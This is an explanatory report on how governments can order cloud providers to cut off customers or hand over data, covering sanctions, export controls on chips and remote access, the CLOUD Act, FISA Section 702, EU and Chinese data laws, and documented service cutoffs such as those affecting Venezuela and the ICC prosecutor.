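# Government power over cloud providers and its effect on where compute is bought

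## Who can give orders about rented compute

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network. A ministry, a bank or a company that trains AI models pays a cloud provider to use machines the provider runs, often in another country. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the world market, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are the large Chinese providers. The industry calls the processing capacity they rent out "compute", which here means mainly servers and the specialised chips that train and run AI systems.

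Every provider must obey the laws of the country where it has its headquarters and of each country where it operates. Those governments can use their laws to make a provider stop serving a customer or hand over the customer's data. Customers who fear such an order can move to a provider under another government, split their work among several providers, build their own capacity, or accept the risk. Each option has drawbacks, and it is hard to choose sensibly among them without knowing which governments could give the order. That depends only partly on where the data centre is.

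### What the customer rents

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, sets out the usual vocabulary and sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. A customer of "infrastructure as a service" obtains processing, storage and network capacity and installs its own operating systems and programs, but the provider controls the underlying machines. The customer generally does not know exactly where those machines are, though it may be able to choose a country or a data centre. A customer of finished software, such as web-based email, controls little more than a few settings.

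A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses servers with their power supply and cooling. Providers group data centres into cloud regions. Each region covers a geographic area and usually takes its name from a nearby city, so a company that rents machines "in Frankfurt" has picked a region.

The region determines where the machines are, but the provider controls them through separate software called the control plane, which it uses to start, stop and update machines and grant access to them. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses the example of launching a virtual server, which is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a computer of its own. The control plane finds a physical machine with room, allocates a network connection, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the security rules. The server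 then runs in what AWS calls the data plane, the part that does the customer's work.

The control plane can be far from the machines. AWS runs the control plane of its identity and access system, which determines who may use what, from a single region in Virginia for all its ordinary commercial regions, according to its *Global services*. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* lists account management there too. AWS can separate regions when it has to. Its regions in China and its regions for the US government have their own identity systems, and according to AWS's *Partitions*, credentials from one group of regions do not work in another.

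AWS wrote this guidance with accidents in mind. If the identity control plane in Virginia fails, a server in Frankfurt keeps running because each region has its own data plane, but the customer cannot change permissions until the fault is fixed. In a cutoff, meaning the withdrawal of a service because of a government order or the legal effect of a government measure, the control plane still works, and the provider uses it to shut the customer out remotely. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, when Microsoft disables a subscription to Azure, its cloud, the customer's virtual machines stop and release their hardware, stored data becomes read-only, and other services are turned off. Permanent deletion follows after one to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription. The reasons Microsoft lists are mostly unpaid bills and spent credit, but the mechanism works the same way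 whatever the reason.

Moving the control plane to Germany would not by itself change this. If the staff in Frankfurt take instructions from a head office in Seattle, an order to the head office still reaches them. Whether they could refuse depends on the law and on how the company is organised.

### Territory, nationality and the origin of the chips

Two principles of international law matter most here. Territorial jurisdiction is a government's legal authority over what is on its territory or happens there. Nationality jurisdiction is its authority over its own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. Germany has territorial jurisdiction over a data centre in Frankfurt, whoever runs it. If a US company runs it, the United States can also claim nationality jurisdiction. Providers often work through local subsidiaries, which have the nationality of the country where they are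 registered, so a foreign government has to act through the parent company.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, distinguish a claim of jurisdiction from control. Several governments may claim authority over the same facility. Which one prevails depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states involved. The government of the country where the facility is located has a practical advantage because it can send officials there. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, note that enforcing a law against infrastructure abroad can be difficult and that other states may contest it. These obstacles matter less when the company's headquarters, managers and bank accounts are within reach of the government giving the order.

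In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off entirely, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order concerned foreign nationals on a shared cloud service, but according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, the only practical way to comply was to cut off everyone worldwide. Anthropic's customers were renting the use of a model rather than machines, but in both cases a government can affect customers abroad through an order to the company that serves them.

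*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) adds a third layer at which a customer may depend on a government, the nationality of the firms that supply the chips, to the territory of the machines and the nationality of the provider. The chip layer is very concentrated. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that the US company Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

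When a French firm rents Nvidia chips in Frankfurt from a US provider, at least six governments or authorities have some power over the arrangement.

| Authority | Its hold | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The machines stand on its territory | Disclosure of data in Frankfurt, a search of the building, seizure of equipment or closure of the site |
| European Union | Germany and France are members | A sanctions listing, which forbids firms under EU authority to deal with the customer |
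| United States | The provider is a US company | An end to the service, or disclosure of data that the provider controls, including data in Frankfurt |
| United States | Nvidia is a US company | A refusal of licences for new or replacement chips, or limits on their resale |
| France | The customer is a French company | Disclosure by the customer itself, or an instruction to stop using the provider |
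| Taiwan and the Netherlands | TSMC makes the chips and ASML the machines for making them | Limits on exports, which would affect later supply |

The United States can control rented compute through orders to cloud providers and through controls on chips. Orders to providers are the stronger power because they can take effect within minutes on machines that are already running. Chip controls are slower because they mainly affect what a buyer can get next, not the chips already installed. For example, Chinese providers imported some of Nvidia's A100 chips before US controls on them took effect, and in October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues still found A100s on offer in nine cloud regions in China. They found no regions there offering the newer H100, which the controls had covered from its launch.

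Which governments have power over the compute also depends on the firm's choices. If it rents from a French provider in Frankfurt, the United States loses its power over the provider but keeps its power through Nvidia. If it rents from Alibaba, China's government gains the power over the provider that the US government had. If it keeps the US provider but moves the work to Virginia, Germany loses its power, and the United States has power over the data center because it is on US territory, as well as over the provider because it is American.

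### How much compute falls under each government

Richardson and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the nationality layer. In 2024 they searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, starting with an AI search tool, and checked every entry by hand. Their final list has 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, representing about $360 billion of investment, some of it only planned. They also recorded who operated each project, counting companies that ran the site or provided the cloud service but not those that only supplied money or hardware.

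| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fairly few of the projects, but theirs are the expensive ones. Chinese companies have a smaller presence, mostly in different countries. US companies were the only operators with any recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only five countries had both. A ministry in Senegal may therefore worry about orders from Beijing, while one in Spain may worry about the same kind of order from Washington.

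The 48% figure for US companies' share of investment is uncertain. The largest gap is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. US companies' share would be 48% if they operated none of it and 84% if they operated all of it. They account for about three-quarters of the investment whose operator is known. The search question was about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, so it probably turned up more of those than ordinary commercial data centres. Public information on China is thin, and many projects disclosed no investment figure. Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity, since the same sum buys different amounts in different countries. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building.

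The same caution applies to the researchers' global figure. They took an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of world capacity is in the United States, and added 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this calculation, the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. Synergy's estimate comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest companies, while the 48% comes from a sample that also includes supercomputers and small national projects. Multiplying the two therefore gives little more than an order of magnitude. But only a very large error would overturn the finding that US jurisdiction based on nationality extends well beyond US territory.

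The best-known source on the territorial layer is a census by Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford. It covers the public offerings of nine providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold roughly 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the census totals at 225 cloud regions, 132 of which offer AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI work. Those 132 regions are spread across 33 countries, with 27 in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Brazil is the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one. If a country counts as sovereign only when domestic companies run the data centres on its soil, the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The census leaves out smaller local providers, which may matter a good deal in their home markets.

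Europe has less AI compute than the United States, though the census might suggest otherwise. The census records whether a region offers a type of chip, not how many, so a region with a few dozen accelerators counts the same as one with tens of thousands. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, but the two countries have only 48 of the 132 regions, or 36%.

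Comparing the successive counts does not measure growth either. An earlier version of the census, from October 2023, covered six providers and found 187 regions, 101 of them with the AI chips it tracked. The later version added three European companies. It no longer listed regions with these chips in Argentina, Chile or Peru, as the 2023 version had, so either providers withdrew chips or the researchers changed what they counted. *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026), from the market data company S&P Global, counted 238 regions in January 2026, up 7% in a year, but it covered a different set of six providers and included regions whether or not they had AI chips. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the Oxford method and now counts at a finer scale than the region, but it still cannot count chips because providers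 do not publish the numbers.

Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip data. The CNAS index, with data to June 2026, covers 185 government-backed projects that aim at national control over AI, and Nvidia supplies 45% of those that build infrastructure. Over three-fifths of the index's infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these involve a US company. A partner may only sell servers, so we cannot tell from these shares who could switch anything off.

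### Cutoff and compelled access

A government with power over a cloud provider can make it withdraw service, which is a cutoff, or make it hand over a customer's data or assist with surveillance, which is compelled access. People often treat both as one issue, "sovereignty", but a measure that protects against one may do nothing about the other.

The June 2026 version of AWS's standard customer agreement sets a lower threshold for ending service at a government's request than for disclosing data to a government. AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to a government unless this is necessary to comply with the law or "a binding order of a governmental body", and to tell the customer about the order if it lawfully can. But it may terminate service immediately, on notice, to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be binding. Customers ordinarily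 have 30 days after termination to retrieve their data, but this promise does not apply when AWS terminates at a government's request. The agreement also frees AWS from liability for failures that result from government orders beyond its reasonable control, and it requires customers everywhere to follow the export and sanctions rules that apply to a US company.

Orders to cut off service and orders to hand over data cause different harms. A customer notices a cutoff at once, and for a hospital or a payment system the first hours may be the worst. When a provider is ordered to hand over data, the service can keep running normally, and the customer may never find out if the law forbids the provider to disclose the order. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds can make stored data useless to whoever obtains it, but it doesn't prevent a cutoff. Keeping a second copy of the work with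 another provider guards against a cutoff, but it adds another company that a government could order to hand over the data.

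## The laws that cut off service or compel access

A government rarely needs to order a provider to cut off a customer. It can use sanctions to forbid companies to deal with that customer, or export controls to require a licence for what the customer uses, and the provider then ends the service to comply with the law. Separate statutes let governments demand data. Judges review some of these demands in advance, but others never reach a judge.

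### Sanctions

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad and signs an order describing who may face sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then names people and organisations. No court approves a sanctions listing beforehand, and the target usually learns of it when OFAC publishes it.

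Once a target is listed, every "US person" must freeze its property and stop providing it with funds, goods or services. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Renting out a server is a service, so a US provider must stop serving the target from Frankfurt as well as from Virginia. The ban also covers any company in which listed persons hold a combined stake of at least half, so a customer that isn't listed itself can lose its cloud account because of its shareholders.

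A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not a US person under most sanctions programmes, although the rules on Iran and Cuba cover subsidiaries. This gives cloud customers little protection, because US persons still help to provide the service if a subsidiary in Dublin depends on engineers in Seattle or a control plane in Virginia.

OFAC can impose civil penalties on a provider that did not know it was dealing with a listed customer. Wilful violations carry a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Because one customer's fees are small compared with that risk, providers have a strong reason to over-comply, that is, to withdraw more service than the law requires.

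IEEPA's Berman Amendment prevents the president from blocking trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. OFAC applies this exception to finished works but not to services for producing new ones, so ordinary hosting gets little protection. Providers can also rely on general licences, which are standing permissions. One for Iran allows some cloud services that support personal communication online. If no general licence applies, a provider or customer can apply for its own licence, for instance to retrieve data. A customer on the sanctions list can ask OFAC to remove its name or sue in federal court, but judges give OFAC wide latitude on national security, and the service normally stays off in the meantime.

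EU member states adopt sanctions by unanimous vote. An EU asset freeze requires companies to freeze a listed person's funds and "economic resources", and forbids them to make either available to that person, directly or indirectly. Economic resources are any assets, tangible or intangible, other than funds, that can be used to obtain funds, goods or services.

Services can fall under this definition. For example, a retailer under sanctions can use rented servers to take orders, so the compute helps it obtain money. The case is weaker for an employee's mailbox. The definition does not mention cloud services, so the provider's lawyers have to judge whether a service is covered, and the authorities of 27 member states enforce the sanctions. The safe choice for the provider is to switch the service off, as happened to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the EU sanctioned it in July 2025.

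EU sanctions bind EU nationals and companies, everyone on EU territory, and any company for business it does at least partly in the EU, so they do not bind a US provider that serves an Indian customer entirely from outside the EU. A company is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. US law allows no such defence against civil penalties. National authorities can authorise exceptions, and a listed customer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the listing. The court has done so when the governments' evidence was too weak.

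Some sanctions cover a type of service without naming any customer. The EU has banned IT consultancy for companies in Russia since 2022, and in October 2025 it added AI and high-performance computing services to its restrictions. OFAC's rules on Russia also cover certain cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

China has comparable powers under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. Government departments can list foreign people and organisations and forbid anyone in China to deal with them. Such a ban would bind Alibaba and a foreign provider's Chinese operations. The law makes the departments' decisions final, so a listed customer cannot challenge them in court.

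### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to go abroad. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Controls can still apply after an item leaves the country. For example, a company in Malaysia that resells a controlled chip to a buyer in Thailand may need a US licence, even if no American takes part in the sale.

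Commerce also keeps an Entity List of parties that need a licence for items they could otherwise buy freely. An Entity List listing is narrower than a sanctions listing because it restricts the supply of items under the export rules rather than all dealings. In September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It then suspended the change until 10 November 2026 after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

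The fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The company must halt the transaction until it has the licence, and its customers may never see the letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often followed by public rules. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was also an "is informed" letter, but the article calls its breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

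A company that receives such a letter can apply for the licence or appeal within the department. Its position in court is weak because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge US agencies. The company can mainly claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

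When a company in Shenzhen rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, only data crosses the border. The US Commerce Department advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity in this way is a service outside the export rules (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Commerce reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, and it reasoned similarly about software that foreigners use on a US server but cannot download.

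Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could therefore rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from a US think tank, puts the possible scale at 670,000 H100-class chips, which would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. The estimate is rough because it relies on outside reports of what Chinese companies rent.

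Commerce first tried to discourage the practice without banning it. In May 2025 it issued guidance on providers that train AI models for companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Supplying chips to such a provider became a "red flag", a warning sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that trained a model that could support those uses risked being put on the Entity List. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China required buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). As late as June 2026, Commerce assured genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips if they otherwise followed the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement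 for Advanced Computing Items*.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give Commerce explicit authority to control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network where that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee.

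The Senate's narrower text covers only the rental of machines (infrastructure as a service), and only by customers linked to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS argues this is too narrow, because the same customer could train its model on a managed platform instead. The House text also appears to cover finished software, which could give Commerce power over access to AI models. Neither version had become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unless the Senate acts, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

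### The November 2026 rule

Commerce went ahead without the bill. Its regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a large amount of compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

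The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to reach the threshold. The count covers all customers from embargoed countries at one data centre, or across several networked centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips across linked sites. WilmerHale calls the threshold low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that Commerce never enforced and has formally withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

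A chip supplier must obtain information about how a data centre checks the customers who will rent the chips, including who owns those customers. If the data centre does not supply enough information, the US Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. A customer with no link to China may therefore have to answer questions about its shareholders before it can rent a large cluster.

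The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre later starts serving companies from embargoed countries above the threshold, Commerce treats this as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. Operators that already provided this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Commerce will decide applications case by case. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for companies from embargoed countries.

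The examples below assume that no other customer from an embargoed country uses the data centre.

| Arrangement | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 700 H100s in Malaysia, a fifth of the data centre's compute | No, the total is about 11.1 million TPP |
| It rents the same 700 chips, but they make up most of the data centre's compute | Yes, on Commerce's reading of an earlier rule from 2023 |
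| It rents 800 H100s in Malaysia | Yes, the total is about 12.7 million TPP |
| It uses 800 H100s in Malaysia only to recommend products to shoppers | No, if the supplier reports the arrangement to Commerce |
| It rents 800 H100s in Virginia | No, the rule covers only data centres abroad |
| A German company rents 800 H100s in Frankfurt to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes, on Jones Day's account |

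Commerce's legal method is to regulate chips that have left the country, so the rule does not cover the chips in the Virginia example. This looks odd for a rule meant to keep US computing power from Chinese companies.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because Commerce sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The rule therefore makes it easier for US cloud providers than for local ones to get chips in those countries.

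John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the regulation as the end of a loophole that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The aim is easy to defend, since a ban on selling chips achieves much less if the same buyer can rent them elsewhere. The dispute is over whether Congress gave Commerce the power to issue the regulation. WilmerHale points out that Commerce had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

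Commerce's case is strongest for new shipments. Requiring a supplier to get a licence because of what the buyer will do with a chip is an ordinary end-use control, which Commerce has applied for decades. The case is weaker for chips already installed. The export regulations help Commerce by defining a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's use or user, but Commerce previously advised that a new cloud customer was buying a service. The case is weakest for the 90-day deadline because, as WilmerHale notes, the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt an operator from.

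Commerce also says that part of the ban is not new. On its reading, a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for" a Chinese company already covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the compute. It now urges companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls Commerce's account of these earlier deals contestable. Commerce's advice that cloud computing was outside the rules was still in effect when the deals were made, so an operator that relied on it would have a strong fairness argument.

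### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June letter to Anthropic raised a similar question about AI models. It required a licence to send the models out of the United States or to "release" them to a foreign national. The release requirement relied on the concept of a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, US rules treat this as an export to China.

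People who use a model through a website or app see only its answers, while its weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's servers. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is therefore a stretch to call this a release. The Commerce Department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because the user has not learned what the technology consists of. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

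Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Distillation shows that answers can carry some of a model's abilities to another company. But if object code is not a controlled release merely because someone could reverse engineer it, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat every answer as one.

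Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that particular answers from a model could instead count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item, such as a missile part. This theory fits the letter poorly, because the letter restricted two whole models and named no such items.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its complaint argues that access through the cloud is not a release and that the models and their answers are informational materials. The second argument comes from sanctions law, where the Berman Amendment limits IEEPA. The amendment does not apply to the Export Control Reform Act, although the export rules have their own exception for widely available software.

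The November rule regulates chips, not the use of models as such, so it does not resolve the question. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Commerce therefore has no entry for weights on its control list, and a future order against a model would probably need another private letter, a new listing or a new law.

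### US demands for data

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant in a drug case for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored on a server in Dublin. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, arguing that a US warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that no search would take place in Ireland, because Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its US offices. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

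Congress settled the dispute before the Supreme Court could rule. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. The government got a new warrant and the Court dismissed the case. Whether a provider must disclose data now depends mainly on whether it can obtain the data. A US parent company that can obtain files from its German subsidiary probably has control of them. A foreign provider with enough business in the United States can also fall under the act.

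The CLOUD Act changed where US orders reach but did not lower the standard for getting one. To obtain the content of emails or files, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause that the material contains evidence of a crime. The act gives them no power to collect data in bulk or end a customer's service, and it creates no new duty to decrypt. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should seek data from a business customer rather than its cloud provider, unless doing so would harm the investigation.

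A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The act has a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but it applies only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident. The foreign country must also have a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. Otherwise, the provider has to rely on comity, a doctrine under which judges weigh the other country's interests against those of the United States. Customers often have no chance to object, because the court can forbid the provider to tell them about the warrant.

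Intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of US companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want. A special court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling the data, but it does not approve individual targets. The government then sends providers a "directive" to assist, usually in secret.

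The agencies don't need to suspect a crime. They may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, or target a foreigner as a pretext for watching an American. Each target must be likely to have foreign intelligence information, which can include information about another country's foreign policy, so a European ministry could be a lawful target. A provider can challenge a directive before the special court and appeal the ruling, but the ministry would probably never know about the directive.

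Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024, after the surveillance courts ruled that one company fell outside the old definition. It now includes most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which can include a company that only runs the data centre. The same law extended Section 702 to 20 April 2026. The expiry date is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because collection can continue under certifications the court has already approved, each of which can last up to a year.

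### European and Chinese demands for data

The EU has a counterpart to the CLOUD Act. Under its e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can order a provider that serves the EU to produce data for a criminal case, wherever the provider keeps it. The usual deadline is ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Only a judge can order the content of messages, and only for sufficiently serious offences. The provider can object if complying would break another country's law, and if the authority insists, a court must review the conflict.

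China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires cooperation when those agencies seek data for national security or criminal cases.

These laws contain limits. Agencies must act "according to law", and the Data Security Law requires strict internal approval before they collect data. But the police can authorise their own searches, and no independent court has to approve a demand first. A company can complain to a higher authority and challenge some administrative decisions in court, but it mostly cannot challenge criminal investigations that way.

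It is less clear how far the duty extends abroad. Huawei has maintained that the intelligence law does not apply to its foreign subsidiaries and does not require it to build secret access into its products. Critics answer that the law still binds the parent company and its Chinese staff. A ministry in Senegal that rents from Huawei therefore has to look beyond the statute and judge whether managers in Shenzhen could reach its data, and whether they could refuse if the authorities asked for it.

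### When complying with one government breaks another's law

A cloud provider that obeys a US warrant for data stored in Frankfurt may breach European law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court or authority's order to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance between prosecutors. Under such a treaty, the US investigator would ask the German authorities, who would obtain the data under German law.

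Article 48 still allows a provider to transfer the data if it has another ground under the GDPR, such as an important public interest that EU or national law recognises. These exceptions are narrow, and a foreign order alone is not a sufficient ground. A provider that makes an unlawful transfer risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to guard against similar foreign demands for non-personal data held in the EU.

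A foreign ban on disclosure is not a complete defence in US courts. In a 1987 case about French aircraft makers, the Supreme Court held that judges may, after weighing the interests on both sides, order a company to produce evidence even if this breaks the law of its own country. A provider can therefore be held in contempt in New York for withholding a file and fined in Dublin for handing it over. China's Data Security Law creates a similar conflict by forbidding companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan.

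Laws can also conflict over whether a provider must cut off a customer. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain US sanctions, mainly those on Iran and Cuba. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran's Hamburg branch without giving a reason. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

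The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract with a customer under US sanctions without explanation. But if the evidence suggests that the company did so to obey the sanctions, it has to prove it had another reason. The court also told national judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company too much. A customer in Bank Melli's position has a fair chance of winning a lawsuit under the EU's blocking statute, but the provider can disconnect its lines long before a court decides.

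## Cases in which a provider withdrew service

Five cutoffs since 2019 are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. Four began with sanctions that did not mention the service, so the provider had to work out what to stop. The fifth, in June 2026, began with a letter from the US Commerce Secretary to the company that ran the service.

### Adobe and Amsterdam Trade Bank

In August 2019 President Trump signed an order that froze the assets of Venezuela's government and forbade US companies to deal with it. In October Adobe announced that it would shut off its online software for every user in Venezuela and gave them about three weeks to download their files. Adobe obtained a licence after talks with the US government and restored service within weeks, according to *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025).

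The order covered the Venezuelan state, and dealings with private Venezuelans stayed legal. Adobe clearly over-complied by cutting off designers and small firms along with the ministries. It was probably cautious because a company that sells subscriptions online cannot easily tell which accounts belong to state bodies or to people acting for them, and it risks a penalty for each one it misses.

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of Russia's Alfa-Bank, which Britain and the United States sanctioned after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The US sanctions also covered the Dutch bank, but the EU had not sanctioned it. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS still blocked its accounts, though none of them is American, and many of its digital suppliers told it they could no longer serve it. The bank was solvent but did not survive the loss of these services, and a court declared it bankrupt on 22 April,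 16 days after the US listing.

Christakis counts this as a digital cutoff, but the bank would probably have failed even with its email working, because it could not use its accounts at other banks. The case is better evidence about the effect of ownership, since the bank lost its suppliers in the EU because of its parent company, even though the EU had not sanctioned the bank itself.

### The prosecutor's email account

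The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. In February 2025 Trump signed an order that led to sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension* (Quell, 2026) describes the sanctions on court staff as retaliation for the court's warrants against Israeli officials and its investigations of US personnel in Afghanistan.

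In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. He had also lost access to his British bank accounts, according to heise online's *Criminal Court*, which summarises the report. Microsoft has not disclosed how much notice he received.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports him saying that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. This does not establish who disconnected the account or who insisted on it.

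The two accounts may be compatible. Microsoft's customer was the court, and the sanctions named Khan but not the court, so Microsoft could keep serving the court as long as Khan no longer received the service. If the court's own administrators removed him as a user after Microsoft explained the legal problem, he would have lost his email because of US sanctions without Microsoft suspending anything. This explanation fits the public statements, but neither side has confirmed it.

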